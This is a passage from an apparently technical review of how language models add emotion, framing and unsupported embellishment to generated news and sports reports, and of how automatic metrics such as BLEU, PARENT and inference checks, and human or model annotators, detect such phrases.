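More evidence about emotional tone comes from experiments in which models rewrite or summarise articles. The articles already have a tone, which the model can keep, strengthen or weaken. A box score or forecast table has no tone, so the results can suggest what models tend to do but not how much emotion they add when writing from data.

*LLMs Enhance Emotional Expression While Maintaining Analytical Depth in News Writing* tested 11 models on 3,623 articles from a local news service in Milwaukee. The models' 39,853 rewritten versions were more emotional than the originals, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.33 for headlines and 0.83 for articles. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average rewritten article was more emotional than about 80% of the original articles, and the average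 rewritten headline was more emotional than about 63% of the original headlines.

The study also found that the added emotion did not seem to make the articles less analytical, but an analytical article can still be unfaithful to the original. A higher emotion score does not show whether the original supported the new wording. For example, an article about a house fire may give a writer good reason to mention grief.

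Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured framing rather than emotion in 15,499 summaries that 27 systems generated from BBC news articles. In one example, the human summary says that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The system's summary leaves out the animals and tells readers how serious the matter is, saying that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal".

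Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. The researchers compared the votes with expert labels for 320 summaries and found that experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" votes, but also considered 16.3% of the "not framed" summaries to be framed. They corrected for these errors with a formula. If *p* is the share of summaries that the models labelled framed, the estimated rate is

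0.778*p* + 0.163(1 − *p*) = 0.163 + 0.615*p*

The estimate always lies between 16.3% and 77.8%, and it reduces any difference between two systems by more than a third. For human summaries, the estimate was about 53% in political news and 31% in health and science. Larger models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often exceeded the human rate in both areas. Smaller models often fell below it, though Pastorino and Moosavi note that these models' summaries were sometimes too poor to convey any clear framing.

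The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison between models, because all 320 expert-labelled summaries came from models and the voting models may make different errors on human writing. The definition of framing includes selective emphasis and omission as well as evaluation and causal claims, so a framed summary may contain nothing unsupported. Systems trained on this type of summary had lower framing rates than the same systems without that training, which suggests that developers can reduce framing. The summaries came from earlier research, and the models were several generations old by late 2026.

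In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that summaries shifted sentiment in more than one direction. Four models from the GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Phi-3 families summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. GPT-4o-mini then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. For each change of category from original to summary, the table gives the lowest and highest share of summaries among the four models.

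| Change from original to summary | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 8.9–13.1% | 2.8–6.9% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.3–8.6% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.0–2.9% | 1.6–2.6% |
| Positive to neutral | 1.9–2.4% | 6.2–21.2% |
| Negative to positive | 0.1–0.7% | 1.4–2.2% |
| Positive to negative | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–1.8% |

In these figures, more summaries moved towards neutral than away from it for every model and both types of text. The difference was small in news, where the models made negative interviews neutral and neutral ones negative at fairly similar rates. It was large in reviews, where 9.5% to 28.1% became neutral and 2.4% to 3.1% stopped being neutral. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. The figures do not show the general shift towards the positive that Kong and colleagues cite.

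The difference in tasks may explain why this appears to conflict with the Milwaukee results. A summary has to leave things out, and enthusiastic detail is easy to cut, while a rewritten article has room for more of it. Generating a match report from a few scores is closer to rewriting an article, because the model has to expand its input.

The percentages also depend on the mix of tones in the originals. If most of the reviews were positive, the most common change would probably be from positive to neutral even if the models treated praise and criticism alike. Some changes may be classification errors, since a text on the border between neutral and negative can switch category with hardly any change in tone.

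## What automatic metrics reward and miss

Researchers usually score generated reports with software, because checking every sentence by hand takes too long. The software compares each report with a journalist's reference text, the source data, or both. Two short reports of Harbor's win over Valley contain the same numbers and show how each method treats embellishment.

| Report | Text |
|---|---|
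| Plain | "Harbor beat Valley 102-99 after trailing at half-time. Harbor scored 30 points in the third quarter." |
| Dramatised | "Harbor stunned heartbroken Valley 102-99 after trailing at half-time. A half-time talk inspired Harbor to score 30 points in the third quarter." |

The quarter scores support everything in the plain report, but not "stunned", "heartbroken" or the effect of the talk in the dramatised one, so a good measure of faithfulness should score the dramatised report lower.

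### Overlap with a journalist's report

BLEU, a score first developed for machine translation, measures how many of a text's word sequences also appear in a reference text. A sequence of *n* words is called an n-gram. If *pₙ* is the share of the text's n-grams that the reference also contains, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

*B* is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the text is at least as long as the reference, and less than 1 if it is shorter.

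Suppose a journalist at the match began, "Harbor stunned heartbroken Valley 102-99 after trailing early." Comparing only the opening sentences, and counting "102-99" as one word, gives these results:

| Share found in the reference | Plain | Dramatised |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5/8 | 7/9 |
| Two-word sequences | 3/7 | 6/8 |
| Three-word sequences | 2/6 | 5/7 |
| Four-word sequences | 1/5 | 4/6 |
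| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The dramatised sentence scores twice as high. If the journalist had written "Harbor beat Valley" instead, the plain sentence would score 0.68 and the dramatised one 0.32. BLEU does not use the table, so which report scores higher depends on the journalist's choice of words.

The same problem affects real systems. Wang notes that hallucinated facts can raise a BLEU score. The reverse happened in the experiment with trimmed training texts, where one system's reports became more accurate but their BLEU score (here on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 16.5 to 10.3. The reports' n-grams matched the references slightly more often than before, but the reports had become shorter than the untrimmed references, and the brevity penalty outweighed the improvement.

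Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, compared neural networks with a simple template system on basketball reports. The template system had the lowest BLEU score, 6.8, although 99.3% of the facts extracted from its reports were correct. For the neural system with the highest BLEU score, 14.5, the figure was 71.8%.

In weather forecasting, Higgins and colleagues included a baseline that reused real forecast discussions from the same weather station. This baseline scored highest on METEOR, another overlap measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest overlap scores but the highest score from a language model judge.

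Using BLEU also assumes that the reference is a good model to copy. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in the *Proceedings of the 18th International Natural Language Generation Conference*, asked people to rate short texts from 1 to 7 on whether they contained only information from the data. Human-written texts averaged 5.05, not significantly different from the two lowest of the seven systems, while the best system averaged 5.82. Clumsy grammar may have influenced the raters, but the result still weighs against treating human texts as the standard of faithfulness.

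### Extracting facts and checking them

Wiseman and colleagues proposed three metrics that compare facts instead of wording. All three start with the same procedure:

1. A program finds every entity (a player, team or city) and every value (usually a number) in a sentence.
2. For each pair of an entity and a value, a neural network predicts what the value measures, such as points or rebounds, or decides that the two are unrelated.
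3. The related pairs become records, such as (Harbor, 102, points).

Let *E* be the set of records extracted from the generated report, *J* the set extracted from the journalist's report, and *T* the set of records in the table. For any set *X*, |*X*| is the number of records in it.

| Metric | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Relation generation | \|E ∩ T\| ÷ \|E\| | Whether the extracted facts are correct |
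| Content selection | \|E ∩ J\| ÷ \|E\| (precision) and \|E ∩ J\| ÷ \|J\| (recall) | Whether the report chose the same facts as the journalist |
| Content ordering | Similarity of the two sequences of records, based on the edits needed to turn one into the other | Whether it put them in a similar order |

Both Harbor reports produce the same three records: (Harbor, 102, points), (Valley, 99, points) and (Harbor, 30, third-quarter points). All three are in the table, so each report has a relation precision of 3/3. The journalist's sentence contains only the two final scores, so both reports have a content selection precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/2. Their content ordering scores are also identical.

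The program never checks "heartbroken" or the half-time talk because neither is an entity or a value that it would extract. Adding ten more such phrases would leave the report's precision perfect. The AFDBench grounding score has a similar gap.

A journalist's report reprinted in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, 2018) shows how much the procedure can miss. One sentence describes Boston's 105-99 win at Indiana as a "battle between two injury-riddled teams" and a "much needed road victory". The extracted list includes nothing from that sentence and goes directly from Indiana's 99 points to its 42% shooting. It also omits the journalist's count of ten ties and ten lead changes, because the table has no column for either.

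Wiseman and colleagues checked their metrics against human judgement, but this check left out the same material. They asked people to count how many facts in each sentence the box score supported and how many it contradicted, and a word like "heartbroken" would fall into neither count.

The metrics also miss many errors of the kind they are designed to find. Thomson and Reiter compared relation generation with human annotations of 21 basketball reports containing 418 errors. The metric found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, which is about 104 errors, or a quarter of the total. It cannot report any other type of error. It missed, for example, the false claim that Toronto "got off to a hot start" by outscoring Miami 64-52 in the first half. The table listed points by quarter but not by half, so the program had no record to check either the score or the word "hot" against.

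### Credit from the table or the reference

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, tried to correct BLEU's dependence on the reference. They worked with short Wikipedia biographies, where 62% of the references contained information missing from the table. Their metric, PARENT, gives an n-gram credit if it appears in the reference or if the table seems to support it. Its entailed precision for n-grams of length *n* is

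Eₚⁿ = Σ [Pr(g ∈ R) + Pr(g ∉ R) × w(g)] × #(g) ÷ Σ #(g)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *g* is an n-gram in the generated text, and each sum covers all the different n-grams of length *n* in that text.
- #(g) is the number of times *g* occurs in the generated text.
- *R* is the reference text.
- Pr(g ∈ R) is the share of those occurrences that the reference can match. If *g* occurs twice in the generated text and once in the reference, it is ½.
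- Pr(g ∉ R) is the remaining share, 1 − Pr(g ∈ R).
- *w(g)* is the estimated probability that the table supports *g*. In the simplest version, it is the share of the words in *g* that appear anywhere in the table.

The overall precision is the geometric mean of Eₚ¹, Eₚ², Eₚ³ and Eₚ⁴. PARENT then combines it with a measure of recall.

"Heartbroken" is not in the Harbor table, so *w(g)* is 0. If the journalist also wrote "heartbroken", the word gets 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, the same credit as a correct score. If not, it gets 0 + 1 × 0 = 0. The phrase "heartbroken Valley" gets half credit even if the journalist did not write it, because one of its two words is in the table.

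For the opening sentences, again counting "102-99" as one word and treating it as present in the table, the results are:

| Journalist's wording | BLEU, plain | BLEU, dramatised | PARENT precision, plain | PARENT precision, dramatised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stunned heartbroken Valley" | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| "beat Valley" | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

PARENT roughly halves the difference between the two reports, but which one scores higher still depends on the journalist's wording. Its recall measure is fairer because it weights each n-gram in the reference by *w(g)*, so a report is not penalized for omitting the single word "heartbroken".

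Dhingra and colleagues gave full credit to a match with the reference because, they argued, a system is unlikely to invent the same unsupported detail as a human writer. Their example is a biography of a drummer whose band, Silkworm, is missing from the table. A system would be unlikely to produce that name by chance.

The argument is weaker for stock phrases in sports writing. If a system has learned to use "held their nerve" in 30% of reports on narrow wins, as journalists do, three in ten of its uses will match the reference by chance and earn full credit.

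A later variant, PARENT-T, compares the text only with the table. *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020) gives its formula. With simple word matching, the plain sentence has a precision of 0.38 and the dramatised one 0.34. The order is now correct, but only because the dramatised sentence contains one more unmatched word. Neither "beat" nor "stunned" is in the table, so both count as unmatched, even though "beat" follows from the score.

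### Checking whether the text follows from the data

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither, in which case the relation is neutral. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network trained for this task to compare texts with their data. Their method has three steps:

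1. A template turns each record into a sentence, such as "Harbor scored 102 points."
2. To find hallucinations, the network takes all these sentences as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. The text passes only if entailment is the most probable of the three answers.
3. To find omissions, the network takes the generated text as the premise and each record in turn as the hypothesis. Any record that the text does not entail counts as omitted.

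Both Harbor reports would fail the omission check because they leave out most of the quarter scores. Dušek and Kasner suggest using only the hallucination check when a system is supposed to choose which facts to report, or checking for omissions only among the chosen facts.

Evaluative and emotional statements are usually neutral. The Harbor table could be true whether or not Valley's fans were heartbroken, so it neither entails nor contradicts "heartbroken Valley". "Impressive" is also neutral unless the premise includes a standard for what counts as impressive. Because a neutral result fails the check, the dramatised report should fail. Of the methods covered so far, only this one could catch the report's embellishments based on their meaning.

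However, the check can reject a fair description. Dušek and Kasner found that it marked "cheap" as an error for a restaurant with a price range of less than £20. It would probably treat "a narrow win" the same way, since the premise contains no rule about which margins are narrow. The plain report might also fail, because the network would have to add up the quarter scores to confirm that Harbor trailed at half-time. Since the check gives one result for the whole text, a single doubtful phrase can make a 300-word report fail. Dušek and Kasner tested only short texts and left long ones for future work.

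Counting the neutral answers would not reliably measure the number of embellishments either. In one of their examples, a text says that customers can bring children to a restaurant, but the data do not mention children. The correct answer is neutral, but the network gave contradiction a probability of 72% and neutral 17%.

### Agreement with human judgement

*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) warns that researchers validate metrics on different tasks, with different statistics and human ratings of uneven quality. Correlations from separate studies are therefore hard to compare.

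Dhingra and colleagues tested several metrics on the same biographies. They asked people to choose the better of two texts, considering naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, the average correlation with these human judgments across two sets of systems was 0.48 for BLEU, 0.70 for relation generation and 0.84 for the simplest version of PARENT.

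These figures measure how well a metric compares whole systems. For individual pairs of texts, BLEU agreed with the human choice 55.6% of the time and the best version of PARENT 60.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A newsroom that wants to check a report before publishing it needs a metric that is accurate on individual texts.

The inference check agreed with expert annotation on 97.8% of the texts from one restaurant description system, but on only 70% of human-written descriptions, whose wording varies more. A dramatic match report is probably closer to the human-written texts.

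In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) compared newer methods with human precision scores on short texts. The correlation was 0.73 for the inference check, 0.81 for prompted GPT-5.1 and 0.89 for the best version of their own metric.

Added content was much harder to detect. On restaurant descriptions that people had labelled as containing additions or not, the inference check did best, with an F1 score of only 32%. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases found.) Part of the problem was that the annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.104 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so no metric could have matched their labels closely.

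### What benchmarks use now

XQDT uses a fine-tuned language model to label each record in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to list any extra facts it finds in the text. Its precision is

P = correct ÷ (correct + extra + incorrect)

This formula, unlike relation generation, penalises content that is not in the table. If the model listed the three embellishments in the dramatised Harbor report as extra facts, that report's precision would be 3 ÷ (3 + 3) = 50%, compared with 100% for the plain report.

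Efimov-Zhang and colleagues created their training examples of extra content by deleting a record from the data or joining two texts. The extra content was therefore ordinary information, such as a birthplace, and not an adjective or a cause, so it is unknown whether a model would list unsupported adjectives or causes. Even on ordinary facts, GPT-5.1 reached an F1 score of only 18% for extra content, compared with 82% for omissions. The test makes extra content look harder to detect than it is, because the model has to word the missing record itself and match the expected wording exactly. The best fine-tuned model still reached 82% for extra content.

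Other recent benchmarks use general language models as judges. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) had no reference texts, so it used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark the errors in each output, with separate categories for misleading and uncheckable statements. For weather discussions, *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) uses a judge with a written scoring guide. The judge scores a text only after the system has opened the weather data and run a forecast. This rule ensures that the system consulted the data, but not that the data support every phrase.

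Language-model judges measure something different from the older reference-based metrics. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) scored texts from six models on WebNLG. The reference-based metrics correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.92, but at only 0.06 to 0.36 with a language model's judgement of faithfulness. Reporting several overlap scores therefore mostly repeats the same measurement.

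### Adapting a metric to evaluation and cause

Relation generation would be the easiest metric to extend to evaluative language, because each of its results refers to a particular fact. The program would need to extract evaluative expressions as well as numbers, link each one to a statistic and look up a licensing threshold. For "an impressive 25 points", it could use Langner and Klabunde's strong threshold. The score could then be

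P = (supported facts + supported expressions) ÷ (all facts + all expressions)

Besides the box score, the program would need averages and standard deviations for players and teams and, for "stunned", an estimate of each team's chances before the match. Suppose a forecast had given Harbor a 20% chance of winning, and the newsroom allowed "stunned" for anything below 30%. Three facts and one expression would then be supported out of the dramatised report's six claims, giving a precision of 4/6, or 67%, but "heartbroken" would still be unsupported.

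The inference check is better suited to causal claims because it can use any text as a premise. If the source data included an interview in which Valley's coach blamed the defeat on Harbor's half-time changes, the check could confirm the sentence "Valley's coach blamed Harbor's half-time changes". It could not confirm that the changes decided the match, because the interview establishes only what the coach believed.

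For market reports, the extra data would be news and prices with exact times, along with the prices of comparable assets. A program could use these to rule out some explanations, such as a speech given after the price fell, but it could not confirm that the others were true.

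## Finding unsupported framing by annotation

A person who checks a report against its data can notice an unsupported word like "heartbroken" even when a program that extracts names and numbers misses it. In error span annotation, people mark the exact words that are wrong or unsupported and categorize each marked phrase. But annotators agree far less about opinions than about numbers.

### Three annotators and six categories

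Several later studies adapted a protocol that Thomson and Reiter designed in 2020 for basketball reports of about 300 words. It has four steps:

1. Each candidate annotates a report whose errors the researchers already know. Anyone who finds at least 70% of them can join.
2. Three annotators separately mark every error in a new report and give each a category. They can consult statistics websites, and they judge whether a statement is true, not whether the system had data for it.
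3. If a sentence could be corrected in several ways, they choose the one with the fewest changes. Suppose a report says that Lou Williams had 30 points and six rebounds, but those figures belong to Solomon Hill. The annotators mark one wrong name, not two wrong numbers.
4. A researcher combines the three sets of marks by majority vote.

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for paid online tasks. Of the 18 people who attempted the test, ten made no effort, four failed and one passed but took no further work. The other three, all men who regularly played or watched basketball, annotated 21 reports from neural systems. Annotating each report cost about $30 and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

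| Category | What it covers | Errors | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A wrong figure, in digits or words | 184 | 67% |
| Name | A wrong person, place, team or day | 105 | 71% |
| Word | Any other wrong word | 80 | 36% |
| Context | A phrase that leads readers to a false inference | 19 | 37% |
| Not checkable | A statement that nobody can check, or that would take too long | 6 | 1 of 6 |
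| Other | Anything else, such as nonsense | 3 | 1 of 3 |

Another 21 errors had no majority category. Overall agreement on categories was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but all three annotators agreed on only about a third of the word errors. Some of the disagreement came from oversights. Thomson and Reiter believe that an annotator who left an error unmarked had usually just missed it.

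This scheme has no category for embellishment. An evaluative expression counts as a word error if the facts contradict it, as when a report calls a team's first half "strong" although the team was outscored in it. Claims about players' worries count as not checkable, as do season averages that would take too long to calculate. In the dramatised Harbor report, annotators would probably mark "heartbroken" and the half-time talk as not checkable. They would mark "stunned" only if they thought the result was no surprise. The error counts therefore don't measure how much embellishment the 21 reports contained.

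The protocol still records more than the evaluation by Wiseman and colleagues, in which raters counted only supported and contradicted facts. The raters also saw single sentences instead of whole reports, so they could not detect a misleading link between two sentences.

### A competition to find the errors

In *Generation Challenges* (2021), Thomson and Reiter describe a competition to find a cheaper substitute for this protocol. The same three annotators marked the errors in 90 reports. Four teams used 60 of the reports to develop their methods, then tried to find the 622 errors in the other 30.

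The 60 development reports contained 1,214 errors, of which 334 were word errors and 37 were not checkable. Thomson and Reiter separate words with a clear definition, such as "outscored", from words with a fuzzy one, such as "strong". Among the fuzzy words, systems misused "led" most often, with 40 errors. If one player has 25 points and no rebounds or assists, and a teammate has 22 points, ten rebounds and ten assists, the first led the scoring but the second arguably led the team. The annotators disagreed about a few such cases, but they were unanimous about most of the misuses, even though the word's definition is fuzzy.

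Each cell below gives recall (the share of errors on the annotators' list that a method found), then precision (the share of the method's marks that were on that list).

| Method | All errors | Word errors | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, software and one person | 84%, 88% | 68%, 73% | 24%, 39% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69%, 76% | 51%, 48% | None found |
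| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52%, 49% | 35%, 30% | None found |
| Laval University, software only | 50%, 33% | 36%, 14% | 50%, 19% |
| Eurecom | 8%, 31% | 1%, 10% | None found |

Laval's software highlighted possible errors, and a person then decided which were real. The software found half of the statements that the three annotators had labelled not checkable, but most of its marks in that category were wrong. The person removed many of the false alarms but also some of the correct marks, so recall fell to 24%.

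Every automatic method missed the same 84 of the 622 errors. Word, context and uncheckable errors made up 45% of those 84, compared with 30% of the full set. One report said that the Nets "got off to a quick start" by "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". The teams had tied the quarter, but no automatic method flagged the error. These methods date from 2021, and language models have improved greatly since then.

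### Errors in journalists' reports

To find out how accurate human writers are, Thomson and colleagues had annotators check 40 of the journalists' reports in RotoWire. The researchers planted 355 simple errors to keep the annotators attentive, and the annotators found 94% of them. Apart from the planted errors, the reports averaged 1.58 errors and 3.25 uncheckable statements each, while reports from neural systems had about one uncheckable statement.

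Journalists often have sources that annotators cannot trace, so this does not mean that they embellish three times as much. Annotators assign the label based on what they could find out, but whether the text is faithful depends on what the writer knew.

Some of the journalists' errors were differences of opinion. In one case, a journalist called the Indiana Pacers "desperate", but the annotators objected that the team had won half its games and had 19 left to play. In another, a journalist described all the Pacers except Paul George as "ice cold". The others had made 22 of 56 shots (39%) between them, and the annotators pointed out that two of them had shot fairly well. In both cases, the writer and the annotators could apply different norms to the same figures.

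Thomson and colleagues also tested whether annotators thought their own marks were open to dispute. Four people reviewed 796 errors in the neural systems' reports, all cases where the original annotators had not agreed exactly. For 697 of these, none of the four expected other annotators to disagree. A majority expected disagreement for only seven.

This result provides little evidence about opinions, because each of the 796 errors had already passed a majority vote, which removes many of the phrases people dispute. Thomson and colleagues also note that subjective words such as "dominated" were less frequent than plain facts.

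### Opinions in play-by-play summaries

In their play-by-play experiment of October 2025, Sundararajan and colleagues split the word category into objective wording, such as calling a jump shot a layup, and subjective wording, such as "pivotal moment". They chose 30 NBA games from December 2024 and January 2025, some close and some one-sided. One of the researchers annotated all 180 summaries.

| Errors per 100 words | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
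|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| Name | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Objective wording | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Subjective wording | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Context | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Not checkable | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| All errors | 4.29 | 3.82 |

Subjective wording made up about 7% of Llama's errors and 16% of Qwen's. Sundararajan and colleagues do not consider it a factual error, because it depends on the annotator's interpretation, but they include it in the totals.

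The total also depended on which of the three input formats the model received. The unstructured version kept each play as a sentence from the original log. The table version gave each play a row, with separate columns for details such as the player, action and score. The JSON version labelled and grouped the same details, which made it five to six times as long as the unstructured log.

| Errors per 100 words | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
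|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |

With JSON or table input, the two models' total error rates did not differ significantly. However, the amount of subjective wording depended on the model as well as the format, and Qwen used more of it with every format. The models did not differ significantly in objective wording. A developer who wants fewer opinions may therefore need to compare models as well as clean up the data.

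The prompt probably raised these rates, because it included instructions to cover momentum shifts and clutch performances and to explain why the key moments mattered, in a story that captured the game's "pace and intensity". Another instruction was to be objective, but a model that writes "pivotal moment" is still roughly following the others, and the annotator counts the phrase as an error.

The rates in the table are based on one person's judgement, and a second person annotated only nine of the 180 summaries. The two annotators agreed on 108 of 112 number errors (96%) but on only four of 13 subjective phrases (31%). One marked six subjective phrases and the other marked 11, so the measured rate could nearly double depending on the annotator.

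Thirteen phrases are also too few to estimate agreement precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 58%, though even the upper end is far below the agreement on numbers. The researchers counted only exact matches, so they would have counted a disagreement if one annotator marked "pivotal" and the other marked "pivotal moment". Thomson and Reiter had removed such differences by hand.

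Qwen wrote that the Lakers' bench "provided a spark", and an annotator marked the phrase because the bench players had combined for six points. The annotator added that some people might accept "spark" for more than ten. If the guidelines had included this informal threshold, both annotators could have applied it.

### Checking against the data alone

Kasner and Dušek, who had earlier developed the inference check, asked annotators a different question. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024), they had them compare each text with its data, not with the world. They built Quintd, a tool that downloads fresh data from public sources, including weather forecasts and ice hockey results. Three small open-weight models and GPT-3.5 turned the data into text. One hundred online workers and GPT-4 then marked errors separately, using four categories:

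- Incorrect: the statement contradicts the data.
- Not checkable: the data cannot confirm or refute the statement.
- Misleading: the statement gives a false impression in its context.
- Other: the text is ungrammatical, irrelevant or repetitive, for example.

The table shows the average number of errors per text. The human count comes first in each cell and GPT-4's count second.

| Model | Data | Not checkable | Misleading | All errors |
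|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Weather | 2.23, 1.93 | 0.58, 0.20 | 7.24, 9.38 |
| Mistral | Weather | 2.47, 0.41 | 1.36, 0.50 | 10.01, 9.71 |
| Zephyr | Weather | 1.01, 0.37 | 0.34, 0.41 | 5.73, 8.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | Weather | 0.57, 0.15 | 0.38, 0.53 | 2.57, 5.02 |
| Llama 2 | Ice hockey | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.09, 0.00 | 2.67, 2.93 |
| Mistral | Ice hockey | 0.92, 0.76 | 0.14, 0.08 | 2.66, 2.73 |
| Zephyr | Ice hockey | 0.61, 0.20 | 0.11, 0.04 | 1.68, 1.82 |
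| GPT-3.5 | Ice hockey | 0.46, 0.17 | 0.07, 0.04 | 1.43, 0.98 |

All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates are of historical interest. GPT-4 found fewer uncheckable statements than the human annotators did in every row, although it often found more errors in total.

The two also marked different words. Across all five types of data in Quintd, people labelled 7.8% of words not checkable, GPT-4 labelled 4.3%, and both labelled 2.0%. The overlap, as a share of all the words that either one labelled, is

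2.0 ÷ (7.8 + 4.3 − 2.0) ≈ 20%

The same calculation also gives 20% for incorrect statements, but only about 3% for misleading ones. Annotators in this study found uncheckable statements no harder to agree on than errors, but found misleading statements much harder, perhaps because they had to imagine what a reader would conclude.

Human annotators and GPT-4 sometimes noticed the same error but labelled it differently. For example, Llama 2 wrote that rain would "last for 3 hours", apparently because the data gave the amount of rain in each three-hour period. A human annotator labelled this "not checkable", while GPT-4 labelled it "misleading".

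Annotators also leave some evaluative language unmarked. In a report on a 5-1 win by the Russian ice hockey team HC Norilsk, GPT-3.5 wrote that Norilsk "dominated" and that their opponents "struggled to keep up". Neither the human annotator nor GPT-4 marked either phrase. In Zephyr's report on the same match, the human annotator marked "quick" in "two quick goals" as not checkable, but GPT-4 did not. The human annotator's choices are defensible because most people would accept that a team winning 5-1 dominated, and the score in each period does not show how quickly the goals came.

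### Language models as annotators

Language models can do this work much more cheaply than people. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with online workers on 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The workers, who had passed a qualification test, cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60. The best models agreed with the workers about as well as the workers agreed with one another.

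That standard was low. The researchers reviewed 108 of the workers' marks and judged only 45% fully correct. They also reviewed 216 of the models' marks, half from a separate task on propaganda, and judged 49.5% fully correct. One recurring mistake was to flag subjective phrases, such as "long-lasting usage", as factual errors. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate.

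In a more recent evaluation, from August 2026, Song and colleagues had three people annotate 240 texts based on Quintd data, using Quintd's four types of error. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement but can fall below zero. Alpha was 0.81 for incorrect facts and 0.87 for other errors, but much lower for uncheckable and misleading statements, and in some cases negative. Song and colleagues attribute the low agreement to subjectivity.

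The rarity of these errors may also help explain the low alpha. Suppose two people check 240 texts, and each finds a misleading statement in five. If they flag only one text in common, they agree about 232 of the 240, or 97%, but alpha is just 0.18. If they flag none in common, they still agree about 96% of the texts, and alpha is slightly negative. A low alpha for a rare error therefore shows that annotators pick different cases, but they may still agree about most texts.

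GPT-5.1 ranked the four systems much as people did, with a correlation above 0.90 between the two sets of scores. Annotation can therefore help compare systems even when individual annotations are unreliable. But the correlation is for errors of all kinds, so it does not show that GPT-5.1 can rank systems by how much they embellish.

### Unclear guidelines or missing facts

Annotators may disagree because the guidelines were unclear or because there was no fact to agree about, and the cause varies from phrase to phrase.

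Many disagreements are only about the category. Kasner and colleagues found that the models' correct marks overlapped with the human marks by 24% if the category had to match and by 51% if it did not. Clearer definitions or fewer categories should remove much of that difference.

Annotators have the relevant figures for words such as "spark", "ice cold" and "desperate", but no shared standard for when those figures justify the words. Licensing thresholds, which specify the figures needed to justify each word, would give them one. Some evidence suggests that detailed instructions help, at least for models. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt, Llama 3.3's F1 score against the researchers' own annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.11, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

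Annotators may not read the instructions, however. Thomson and Reiter gave annotators a glossary to settle disputes over terms such as "frontcourt", but later dropped it. An annotator who already had a meaning in mind might never look the word up. An annotation tool could avoid this problem by showing the threshold and the player's average beside each evaluative expression.

"Heartbroken Valley fans" is different because no guideline can tell annotators how the fans felt. They can still agree that the table has no record of the fans, if they are asked that. Sundararajan's two annotators agreed on five of eight uncheckable statements, a higher rate than for subjective wording, although the numbers are tiny. The low agreement in Song and colleagues' study suggests that annotators who are asked about the data also need to know how much they may infer from it, such as whether a 5-1 score is evidence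 that the losers struggled.

Annotators usually have neither a record nor an accepted norm for checking phrases such as "classic match" and "flashes of brilliance". A newsroom could define "classic", but agreement among annotators who followed the definition would reflect the rule rather than a shared opinion of the match. Without such a rule, it may be better to publish how many annotators objected to a phrase than to take a majority vote. Under the 2020 protocol, an opinion is left off the final list of errors if only one of three annotators disputes it.

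An experiment could separate the two explanations by having two groups annotate the same reports, one with general instructions and the other with thresholds and players' averages. If unclear guidelines are the main problem, the second group should agree much more than the first about "impressive" but hardly more about "brilliance". None of these studies made that comparison with human annotators.

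## Methods that limit embellishment

Annotators find unsupported phrases after a system has written them. Developers can also act earlier, by changing the system's training texts, input data, word-selection method or prompt. For example, they can set licensing thresholds, supply the input as JSON, or reward style only when the content is supported. Other measures often make reports shorter or less complete, and few researchers have measured how they affect adjectives, causal claims and emotional language.

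### Cleaning the reference texts

When Wang trimmed the RotoWire reports, retrained systems became more accurate. The input was a set of box scores with journalists' reports, and the output was the same box scores with shorter reports. A program worked through each report in three steps:

1. It linked each number to a player or team, and each pronoun to the player or team mentioned most recently.
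2. It looked for each number in the box score.
3. It kept consecutive sentences about the same player or team if any number in them matched the box score, and deleted them otherwise.

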